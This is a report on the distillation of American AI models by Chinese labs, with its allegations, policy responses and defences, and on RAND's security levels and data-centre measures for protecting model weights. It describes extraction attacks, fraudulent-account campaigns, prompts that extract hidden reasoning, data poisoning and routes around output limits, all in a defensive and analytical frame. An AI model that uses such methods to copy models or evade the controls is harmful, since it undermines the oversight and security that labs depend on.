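loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability the student gave to the first token of the teacher's answer, p₂ is the probability it gave to the second token after seeing the first, and so on. A token given a 1 per cent probability adds 4.6 to the loss, and one given 90 per cent adds only 0.1. Training therefore changes the student most where it would have answered differently from the teacher. After enough examples, the student also answers new prompts more like the teacher.

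A teacher model can help a student in ways that involve no imitation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes developers using a stronger model to write practice problems, remove errors from training data, or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Grading matters more as tasks get harder. Almost any model can confirm that 1 + 2 = 3, but only a very capable one can judge whether someone has translated a large program into another programming language without breaking any features.

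Leading models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and a student model learns more from these reasoning traces than from the answers alone. If the answer to a maths problem is 204, a student trained on just that number has a token or two to learn from and may only learn to guess. A trace of several thousand tokens shows how to set the problem up, what to check and when to give up on an approach, all of which the student can reuse on other problems.

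Traces also make later reinforcement learning more productive, because the student learns mostly from attempts that succeed. In a hypothetical case, a student that solves a certain kind of problem once in 10,000 tries will probably learn nothing from 1,000 attempts. If imitating traces raises its success rate to one in ten, the same 1,000 attempts give it about 100 successes to learn from. CNAS describes the same effect, in which each gain makes the next stage of training more effective.

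### Theft, extraction and permitted copying

Someone who steals weights gets the teacher itself, including its trained refusals. A student is a different model, often with a different architecture, and may be weak at anything the prompts did not cover. Anthropic warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, but it depends on whether the student's developer trains it to refuse dangerous requests.

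Model extraction, in the strict sense, means recovering some of the teacher's weights through its API. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this on a small scale in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). For under $20 in queries, they recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. The method relied on details about token probabilities that the APIs gave customers at the time, and it did not recover the layers beneath. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make it harder. Politicians and journalists now often say "model extraction" when they mean distillation, so an "extraction attack" in a bill or a news story usually does not involve recovering weights.

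Much distillation is lawful. CNAS cites Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller models, and the Allen Institute for AI, which used distillation to develop its open model Olmo 3. OpenAI sells tools that let business customers distill its models for their own use. Unauthorised distillation uses the same technique without the developer's permission. CNAS reserves the term "adversarial distillation" for unauthorised extraction that serves a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction. That definition would exclude an American start-up that opened a thousand false accounts to copy Claude.

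### What the labs and the US government allege

The most detailed company account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. Anthropic said that three Chinese labs had conducted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Lab | Exchanges | Main targets | How Anthropic identified the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, acceptable replies to politically sensitive questions | Request data led to specific researchers |
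| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of software tools, operating a computer, interpreting images | Request data matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools | Request data and infrastructure; timing matched its product plans |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the labs went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. The 16 million exchanges averaged about 670 per account, which an honest programmer could easily reach, so a limit on each account would have done little to stop the labs.

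Anthropic caught MiniMax distilling its models before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. An honest customer might do that too, but tens of thousands of near-identical prompts from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill, are harder to explain innocently. Outsiders cannot check the logs, and Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses, but it says that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their platforms.

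OpenAI made a similar accusation that month, telling the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. Google has described a single campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at reasoning traces, though CNAS notes that Google did not say who was responsible.

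On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, sent federal agencies a memorandum accusing mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. The memorandum, quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, describes "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and attempts to trick models into revealing proprietary information. In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, as Johnson (2026) reported in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*.

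On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. They call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data it obtained through distillation.

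The advisory's dates are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the twelve include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025. DeepSeek had also released R1 in January 2025, before most of the twelve existed. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, or may have merged lists from different periods.

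The advisory's list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, so Moonshot would not have needed to evade any access controls to train on its answers. The advisory also mentions that MiniMax used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, for its own software development, which may have broken Anthropic's terms but is not distillation. These examples don't disprove the central accusation, but they make the advisory, which gives conclusions without the underlying records, weaker support for the finer points than its long lists suggest.

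### China's reply

The next day, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and said that US companies extensively distill Chinese models. The spokesperson also said that some US companies put unfair geographical restrictions in their user agreements. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The state newspaper Global Times complained in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies had provided no evidence.

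The ministry is right that distillation is common, as the agencies themselves say. But its reply does not address the false accounts or the resellers, which distinguish the alleged campaigns from ordinary practice. An American company that wants to distill an open-weight Chinese model can download it without a false identity. The complaint about geographical restrictions is stronger, because a Chinese lab could not buy access from Anthropic under its own name.

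Some Chinese specialists speak more frankly than the ministry. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, as saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* describes published Chinese work on distilling models without being detected, much of it by researchers linked to the armed forces, the defence industry or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. This work shows that the researchers have interest and skill in covert distillation, but it is not evidence about what the six companies did.

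### How much of China's progress it explains

The agencies call distillation the "core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. CNAS similarly reasons that well-run firms in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to invest so much in something that didn't pay off. This investment is good evidence that the firms find distillation worth the money. But a company might pay just as readily for a modest improvement, so the size of the effort does not show how much the models improved.

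The published figures fit the claim better for some companies than for others. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the exchanges Anthropic reported contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. A third of this would be 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens of example answers that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, not orders of magnitude more, as CNAS argues. Of the three labs, DeepSeek accounted for about 1 per cent of the exchanges and MiniMax for nearly four-fifths. If the average exchange was the same length for each lab, DeepSeek would have obtained 1.4 billion to 3.6 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning set. MiniMax would have obtained roughly 120 billion to 310 billion, a very large amount of post-training data for any lab.

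Anthropic's figures cover only the traffic it detected on Claude, so DeepSeek may have taken much more from other companies. But based on the public numbers, the case that distillation is the core of a lab's work is weakest for DeepSeek, even though its success did the most to start the argument over it.

The release dates also limit what distillation from Fable 5 can explain about Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and K3 was already out when the White House made its accusation in July, so Moonshot had at most about six weeks to collect Fable's answers and train on them. That is long enough to improve a model in post-training but very short for pre-training one with 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot must already have had a strong model of its own, though answers from earlier Claude and GPT models could have helped build it.

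Chinese labs' own research accounts for some of their progress. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, learned to reason through reinforcement learning without first imitating worked examples. Distillation may still have contributed, because R1-Zero's base model may have learned from text generated by American models. Just Security's analysis, which is highly critical of the Chinese labs, concludes that their efficiency gains did not rest on engineering "alone", which implies that engineering played a real part. Computing power also matters. CNAS lists smuggled chips, rented foreign hardware and Chinese-made chips as ways China is trying to close the gap. Distillation reduces the computing these labs need, because American data centres generate the training data.

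Nobody has measured how much distillation alone has improved Chinese models. The direct test would be to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, but CNAS points out that analysts have neither the model nor the data, and that the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming than on abstract puzzles, but one would expect this whether Chinese labs had copied programming skills or had put their limited resources into the skills that customers pay for.

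Epoch AI has made small-scale measurements of public distilled models and found clear gains on particular benchmarks. These gains and the volume of traffic make it likely that distillation has sped up Chinese post-training, especially for coding and tool use. The public evidence is not enough to support the stronger claim that distillation is the core of the six companies' work. If that claim is right, Chinese models should fall noticeably further behind than the six to seven months ChinaTalk estimated, because American labs have been tightening access during 2026.

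Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent drew a more comforting conclusion from the same charge. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) quotes him as saying that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". That would be roughly true of a lab that only imitated one teacher model. But a student model can learn from several teachers with different strengths, and reinforcement learning can then make it better than all of them at tasks where a computer can check the result.

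### Defences and who pays for them

Labs can make it harder to open false accounts. Anthropic has strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that distillers exploited most. Students, independent researchers and small firms therefore have to prove more about themselves, and some will find that hard.

Labs can also look for suspicious traffic. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the signs the agencies recommend watching for, including round-the-clock use, new subscriptions that reach their limits almost immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike. An honest business that runs automated jobs overnight will show some of the same signs.

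False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose 100 of a lab's 100,000 accounts belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90 per cent of them but flags 1 per cent of honest customers. The detector would flag 90 distillers and about 1,000 honest customers. Combining several signs across many accounts should give much better results, but distillers will adapt to whatever the lab checks.

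The agencies suggest that a lab could limit the depth of the model's reasoning for a flagged account, vary the model's style or switch the account to a weaker model, all without telling the user. This wastes a distiller's money without revealing that the lab has noticed. But a wrongly flagged customer would also get worse answers, with no explanation and no reason to appeal. A researcher testing the model could publish false results, which is presumably why the agencies say that labs should inform safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model's responses. The agencies also mention adding controlled noise to answers, a technique called differential privacy, but accept that it can make a model less accurate.

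Many labs hide their models' reasoning or show only a summary. This removes the most useful training material, but a distiller can still collect final answers or use the model to grade a student model's work. CNAS says that American models also remain vulnerable to prompts that extract their reasoning. The software that handles reasoning traces can be another weak point. In October 2026, the security firm Xint reported a flaw in how OpenAI handled them.

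Anthropic introduced new safeguards the same month. One of them, "preserved thinking", stops users from changing earlier parts of a conversation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Software developers who edit conversation histories for ordinary reasons, such as shortening them, may have to find another way. Hidden reasoning also makes all customers less likely to spot where the model went wrong, because they see only its conclusion.

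When a distiller spreads requests over several companies, each company sees only a small part of the campaign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share information about distillation by April 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Cloud companies hold much of the information that these companies still lack. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Web Services, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to show the companies that make the models what customers send or receive. Weakening that promise would help catch distillers but would also expose the confidential work of hospitals, law firms and other honest customers.

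Query limits, which also appear in RAND's security benchmarks, have the same basic problem as the other measures. A strict limit on each account hurts honest heavy users first, and a distiller with 20,000 accounts can stay below almost any limit those users would tolerate.

### Espionage, breach of contract or neither

If Anthropic's account is accurate, the Chinese labs broke its terms of service by using false accounts and evading its ban on access from China. That would be a breach of contract, and lying to open the accounts may also be fraud. Espionage is harder to establish, because the economic espionage law used against Linwei Ding covers only trade secrets, and an answer that a lab will sell to any customer is hard to call a secret. A model's hidden reasoning is more likely to qualify, because the lab withholds it.

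The link to the Chinese state is also weak. The agencies say the government was probably aware of the campaigns, but they do not say it ordered them. A company that copies a rival's product to sell its own has a commercial motive and needs no prompting from an intelligence service, although the armed forces may also benefit.

According to 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, the White House considers the main federal laws on hacking and trade secrets inadequate against large-scale distillation. The Straits Times reported that Republicans on the House China committee want the Commerce Department to "treat model extraction as industrial espionage". That would be a policy decision, not a finding that the companies had spied. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that American labs also face lawsuits from authors, artists and news organisations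 who say the labs trained on their work without permission. Those suits weaken the labs' moral complaint, but they don't excuse the use of false accounts.

The main bill is H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 April 2026. It would have the government assess foreign extraction attacks on closed American models and publish a list of the attackers, according to FDD Action (2026), a group that supports the bill. Companies on that list could face financial sanctions or be added to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them.

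Critics cited by 何 say that the bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service. Each company writes its own terms and can change them at any time, so a private contract could determine who faces federal sanctions. The critics would limit the law to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and require a public summary of the evidence against each company on the list. Both changes seem sensible, given the errors in the September advisory. They would also protect ordinary research without weakening the case against anyone who runs thousands of false accounts.

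The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that carrying it out would cost about $35 million through 2031. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026). The Commerce Department can already put companies on the Entity List, but Zhou found that as of October it had not done so to Chinese open-weight developers over distillation.

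According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, a milder bill that two House members introduced on 22 October would have NIST define distillation attacks and work with industry on voluntary standards for preventing them. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three bills on chips and chip-making equipment to the annual defence package. H.R. 8283 was not among them.

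## The five security levels for model weights

Output limits and checks on customer accounts each block only a few of the routes to a model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* proposes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to help labs work out which combination of measures would keep out a particular kind of attacker. Each level matches a grade of attack, from OC1 to OC5, and comes with a list of measures that RAND calls a benchmark.

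### What each level claims

| Level | Strength of the claim | Attacks covered |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Can likely thwart | Amateur attempts (OC1) |
| SL2 | Can likely thwart | Most professional opportunistic efforts (OC2) |
| SL3 | Can likely thwart | Cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3) |
| SL4 | Can likely thwart | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) |
| SL5 | Could plausibly be claimed to thwart | Most of the attacks to which the most capable states give the highest priority (OC5) |

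RAND does not put a percentage on "likely", and "most" covers a wide range. A system that stopped 95 of 100 OC4 operations would thwart most of them, but the other five would still steal the weights.

The SL5 wording is weaker still, since a claim can be plausible without being likely. People tend to drop these hedges. Even RAND, when introducing the scale, describes an SL5 system as one that "is protected from" such operations. Thiergart and colleagues, who turned SL5 into a draft standard, keep "could plausibly" but omit "be claimed to", and they apply the claim to top-priority operations in general, not just most of them.

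Each security level is defined by the attacks a lab can withstand, and its benchmark is RAND's estimate of the minimum measures needed to withstand them. A lab could implement every measure and still lose its weights to a method nobody had thought of, or it could reach the same level with different measures. An inspector can check whether a lab has implemented the SL3 benchmark, but judging whether the lab is really at SL3 requires predicting how it would fare against attacks that may not have happened yet.

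Many general security frameworks have moved away from fixed levels and let each organisation set its own requirements. RAND thinks this is reasonable for a company that mostly risks its own money. But two labs could reach very different conclusions about what it takes to stop the same state, and the public could suffer if one of them was wrong. Labs had also begun to promise stronger security for more dangerous models without concrete plans to provide it.

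### How RAND assigned the measures

RAND's basic rule was to put each measure in the lowest level whose attackers have more than a 20 per cent chance of success with the vector it blocks (a feasibility score above 1). Bribery, for example, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so the benchmarks introduce an insider threat programme at SL3. Side channels score 1 for OC1 to OC3, so the first protection against them comes at SL4.

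RAND did not always follow the rule strictly. For example, finding a less secure copy of the weights scores 2 even for amateurs, so the rule would put the remedy in SL1, but the first measure that tracks copies appears in SL2. RAND revised the lists repeatedly with its experts, partly to account for how measures interact and to provide a backup when one fails.

The rule also leaves some risk uncovered at every level except perhaps the highest. Nine vectors score 1 for OC3, so SL3 does not have to include measures against them, even though a score of 1 does not rule out success. If a criminal group tried all nine and had an independent 5 per cent chance with each, it would succeed with at least one 37 per cent of the time. At 1 per cent each, the figure would be about 9 per cent. Success with one vector is only a step towards the weights, and SL3's general defences would stop some of these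 attacks. Still, RAND's rule applies to each vector separately and sets no limit on the combined risk.

### What each level adds

Each benchmark includes everything in the levels below it. The table shows how a few of the requirements change.

| Requirement | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | Mostly with standard cloud providers | Only on servers | A few centrally managed stores | Physically separate set-ups | An isolated network or sealed devices |
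| Deadline for updating staff devices | Two weeks | Seven days | Two days for critical updates | As SL3 | As SL3 |
| Security staff | Possibly one person | A team on call at all hours | 24 people or 5 per cent of all staff, whichever is more | About 100 | No new figure |
| Independent layers of defence | No figure | No figure | Two | Four | Eight |

SL1 is ordinary good practice. The lab encrypts the weights, logs who opens them, gives staff only the access they need and requires two-factor authentication. RAND advises companies at this level to buy established security products, because home-made ones are more likely to add flaws than remove them.

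At SL2, a lab can no longer keep the weights on laptops. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that some researchers' laptops still held them. An SL2 lab stores its encryption keys in a dedicated management system, and staff need a physical security key to reach the weights. The lab can have many copies but must protect them all to the same standard, so it either blocks unauthorised copying or regularly searches its network for stray files. An outside company must also test the lab's defences.

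SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. The whole development team may still have access to the weights, and so may anyone who takes over a team member's account.

SL3 deals with this by reducing the number of people and programs that can access the weights. Even authorised researchers cannot read the file directly. They can use an interface that returns only answers or the signals needed for training, or run any code they like on a machine with a strict output limit. For the most flexible work, they can use an isolated computer in a room where nobody may bring in or take out electronic devices. The lab has to check each interface carefully, because someone could copy the whole model by repeatedly calling a function that returns a single weight.

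RAND suggests allowing 100 people to use the output-limited machines, 50 to use the isolated ones and 20 to copy the weights. Its experts disagreed strongly about such numbers. Some thought weights could be secure only if at most a few dozen people had access, while others thought such a strict limit was unnecessary or unworkable.

RAND's example figures for the output-limited machines are inconsistent. It suggests a total limit of less than 1 per cent of the model's size per year, which is 10 gigabytes for a 1-terabyte model. But it also suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each of up to 50 researcher accounts, which adds up to 600 gigabytes a year. Brown, Rivera and colleagues compressed a small model 14-fold. If the 1-terabyte model could be compressed as much, one dishonest researcher would need about six years to take out a copy, and someone who controlled all 50 accounts would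 need about six weeks. A lab therefore needs to enforce the total limit as well as the individual quotas.

The SL3 insider programme includes background checks for all staff and further screening every six months for people with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40 per cent of cases other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. The lab also pays an elite red team to attack it, and gives the team its code, its system designs and an employee's login.

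SL3 is also the first level to require independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. If an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of beating any one layer, the chance of beating two is 9 per cent. It falls below 1 per cent for four layers and below 0.01 per cent for eight. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator's account can switch off all eight, an attacker only needs to steal that account.

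At SL4, RAND does not rely on software alone for the most critical defences. The weights stay in physically separate set-ups, and hardware, such as a low-bandwidth cable, limits how much data can leave. Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted except inside protected hardware. That hardware runs only code that the lab has audited and that can output only the model's answers. To test the isolation, the lab also runs software alongside the weights that constantly tries to copy itself out. Rinberg and colleagues designed their monitoring scheme to help labs move from SL3 to SL4 by making a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

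The output limit is hard to reconcile with a large public service. RAND's example is 5 per cent of the model's size per year across all connections, or about 400 tokens a second for a 1-terabyte model. Rinberg estimates OpenAI's traffic at about a terabyte of text a day, some 7,300 times that limit. If the limit applied separately to each protected set-up, a lab could spread its customers over thousands of them, but a thief who got into many set-ups could combine the pieces of the weights taken from each.

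RAND says the right figure needs more research. Its experts argued heatedly about such limits, which some thought extremely useful and compatible with normal work and others considered ineffective and very disruptive. The sceptics seem right that a limit this low would cripple a popular chatbot. Such a limit looks much more practical for research machines, which have less reason to send out large amounts of data.

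SL5 requires the lab to keep every copy of the weights either on a completely isolated network or in sealed devices that can run and fine-tune the model but cannot output the weights. People could take at most 50 gigabytes a month out of the isolated network. For a 1-terabyte model, this is 12 times RAND's example limit for SL4, so the protection depends heavily on the several people who must review and approve each removal. RAND expected labs to use the sealed devices for all their services, but did not know of any existing ones. Nobody works on the system alone, and losing a key means permanently losing the data. The lab accepts an outage if fixing it quickly would break a security rule.

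RAND (2024) concluded that SL5 was not yet possible. It gave five years as an example of how long the necessary measures might take to develop and deploy. It advised starting soon on physical bandwidth limits, sealed devices, and isolated networks for training and research. It thought labs could complete most of its urgent recommendations, such as centralising copies and reducing access, within about a year.

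RAND has since become more optimistic about part of SL5. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that proven technology is already enough to build SL5 facilities for running trained models. The proposed facilities have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A lab could not simply move a public chatbot into one, and the design does not cover training. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to give the government and industry the option of SL5 if it became strategically important.

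### A secure store and a weaker partner

A lab might protect its own copy of a model to the SL4 standard but serve customers from a partner's data centre that meets only SL2. The partner might be a cloud company or a customer that insists on running the model on its own machines. Either way, the partner's machines need a working copy of the weights.

The model is then protected to SL2 at best, because a thief can target the partner's copy instead of the lab's. Suppose a state has a 5 per cent chance of stealing the weights from the lab and a 60 per cent chance of stealing them from the partner. If the two attempts are independent, the state has a 62 per cent chance of getting at least one copy. Making the lab's defences perfect would lower this only to 60 per cent.

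The arrangement also breaks RAND's rules. SL3 requires any supplier that could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the lab, and SL4 bans all third-party access to the weights. SL2 protection would not cover the partner's staff, whom the lab has not vetted.

The lab could pay to bring the partner up to SL4, or try to let the partner run the model without being able to read the weights. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a scheme of the second kind from OPAQUE, a confidential computing company. The weights arrive encrypted, and a separate service releases the key only after the partner's hardware proves it meets conditions the lab has approved. The lab can withdraw access if those conditions change.

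OPAQUE tested the exchange on an Nvidia H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers. Its public test suite uses synthetic evidence, so passing it shows that the code's logic works, not that a particular machine is secure. A more basic weakness is that an attacker who extracts a signing key from a chip can produce signatures that the service cannot distinguish from genuine ones. Researchers have shown that physical attacks on such chips are possible, and a dishonest technician at the partner would have the access these attacks require.

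Such a scheme could make the partner's copy much harder for an ordinary hacker to steal, but it would not raise the partner to SL4, which also requires guards, isolation and hardware limits on output. In the long term, RAND expects a lab at SL5 to take a similar but stronger approach and give partners only the sealed devices.

### Objections to a single scale

A lab's weaknesses can be hard to see from a single security level. One lab may have excellent network security but barely vet its staff, while another has the opposite problem, and both could be at SL2. A separate score for each category of attack would show them what to fix. It still makes sense to use the lowest score as the overall level, because a thief needs only one weak spot. A lab should therefore publish the level of its least protected copy of the weights in its weakest category, although it will be tempted to quote its best.

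Any long list of measures can also turn security into box-ticking, since a lab might enforce every rule perfectly and still have the wrong rules. Partly for this reason, RAND describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, report a security practitioner's view that adding controls to general-purpose systems has "limited upside". They favour systems built for a single purpose.

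The experts' disagreements make the lists harder to use. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 benchmark would stop every kind of attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also agreed more about which measures to include than about which mattered most, so a lab that can't yet afford the whole list gets limited help in choosing where to start.

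The testing that RAND builds into the benchmarks is probably the best protection against box-ticking. If a red team steals the weights, the lab has not reached its target, however many items on the list it has completed. Without some common list, though, outsiders would have little basis for comparing labs.

RAND has since moved closer to a formal standard with *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, which sets out 262 security controls against organised cybercrime and insiders. RAND adapted the controls from NIST's catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, and designed them for labs to introduce in stages over 6 to 12 months. They address 31 attack vectors, about as many as were within OC3's reach by RAND's 2024 scores.

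Auditors who know the NIST catalogue should find the new standard easier to check than the 2024 list, but the new standard's length also makes box-ticking more tempting. Other standards are on the way. NIST (2026) scheduled a July workshop session with talks on RAND's SL3 standard, the SL5 draft and a government framework for AI data centres. "SL3" can now refer to RAND's definition, its 2024 benchmark or its 2026 standard, so a lab that claims to have reached SL3 should say which it means.

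SL3 also covers two very different kinds of attacker, criminal groups and insiders with access to the weights, and a lab must defend against both to claim it. A lab that fears criminal hackers but trusts its small staff may not want to pay for the insider programme that the benchmark requires. But the requirement seems right for a frontier lab, since a hacker who takes over an employee's account has much the same access as a dishonest employee.

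The grouping also leaves a gap. RAND's definition of OC3 gives each attacker either skill or access, but a gang that recruits a senior researcher has both. SL3's two layers and limits on reading the weights should help against such a gang, but it is unclear from the definition whether they would be enough.

The benchmarks also date from 2024, and parts of them now look outdated. RAND told labs to assume that a thief could shrink the weights at least tenfold, which is close to the 14-fold compression that Brown and colleagues later achieved. But the deadlines for software updates look much too long. SL3 allows seven days to install critical updates on the systems that serve customers, but in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 helped researchers turn a flaw into a working attack within about a day. An attacker who did the same with a newly published flaw could have most of a week to use it. RAND also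 sets its access limits as a number of people, although many labs now give AI agents access to their internal systems.

RAND could fix much of this without changing the definitions of the levels. If AI raises criminals' score on an attack vector from 1 to 2, RAND's rule moves the corresponding measure from SL4 to SL3. A lab that met SL3 in 2024 might then no longer meet it. A claim to have reached a level therefore needs a date, and the lab has to test it again as attackers improve.

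## Building data centres to withstand a state

A lab could introduce RAND's SL3 controls in 6 to 12 months. SL5, which is meant to withstand a top state's highest-priority operations, would take years because it depends on buildings, chips and staff that a lab cannot get quickly.

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, dated March 2026, sets out the work that labs would have to start early. Its 43 controls add to NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue and concentrate on constructing facilities, influencing chip designs and building a vetted workforce. They leave out many other measures that SL5 would need. The task force behind the draft wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029, and labs to be able to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

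That may be too late for the models the draft is most concerned with, those of labs close to automating AI research. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated researchers by 2028. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, the non-profit that hosts the task force, says SL5 will probably not arrive before automated research unless efforts speed up.

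### Cutting the network off

Under the draft, a lab would train its most capable models and use them internally on an air-gapped network. The network would contain "weight enclaves", smaller isolated areas for the machines that need direct access to the weights. Only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed could run in the enclaves, so researchers could not write a program and run it there immediately. Experiments designed by AI models would run on confined machines elsewhere on the network.

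Hardware would also cap how much data could leave each enclave. The cap works only if the model is much larger than the output the lab needs from it. To keep the output small, the draft suggests removing the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave. The model could also send out only high-level plans for experiments, which weaker models outside the enclave would carry out.

An air gap's main weakness is that a lab still has to bring in training data, software and new hardware, all of which can carry an attack. The draft proposes holding outside data in a separate staging area until automated checks clear it, with people reviewing whatever the checks flag. But it also says that the best available checks are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) mentions research in which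 the number of poisoned examples needed to corrupt a language model stayed nearly constant regardless of the training set's size. A filter that catches most poisoned examples may therefore still let through enough to do damage.

### One-way links

A data diode carries data in only one direction because it has no hardware for sending anything back. *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) describes an AI terminal that receives data this way and has no return path to any outside network. Even if an attacker got malicious code into the terminal, the code could not send the weights out through the diode.

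An inbound data diode, which lets data in but not out, suits someone sitting at a terminal inside the data centre, but a data centre with users elsewhere also needs an outbound diode to send them answers. Separating the two directions makes each easier to inspect, and nobody can use the outbound link to send commands in. But malicious code inside could still hide stolen data among the answers, so the lab would need to limit and check what goes out. One-way links are also awkward because the sender gets no confirmation that the data arrived.

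### Protecting the weights while a chip uses them

A chip has to decrypt the weights before it can use them. Confidential computing protects the decrypted weights even from an attacker who controls the machine's operating system.

Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* explains how this works on the company's Blackwell accelerators, chips for AI calculations. Nvidia fuses a secret signing key into each accelerator at the factory. Before the owner of the weights sends anything sensitive, the accelerator and the host computer's main processor produce signed reports of their identity and software. A verification service compares these with records of machines known to be sound, a check called attestation. If everything matches, the owner releases the key that decrypts the weights.

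Confidential computing can slow chips only slightly. Nvidia reports that its chips reach up to 98 per cent of their normal speed when running models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that B200 accelerators lost about 1 to 3 per cent of their output when well configured, but 30 to 40 per cent with standard software. Nvidia sells the chips, and Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so neither source is disinterested. Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. At that level of spending, a 2 per cent loss would mean buying about $55 million more computing to serve the same customers, and a 35 per cent loss about $1.5 billion more.

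Part of the slowdown depends on how much time the chips spend exchanging encrypted data, so training that involves a lot of this exchange could slow down more than inference does. Nvidia removed the encryption between chips in one mode for linking several accelerators to improve performance, so anyone who can tap those links can read the data. Nvidia says on its *Confidential AI Solutions* page that its newer Vera Rubin system protects a whole rack at near-normal speed.

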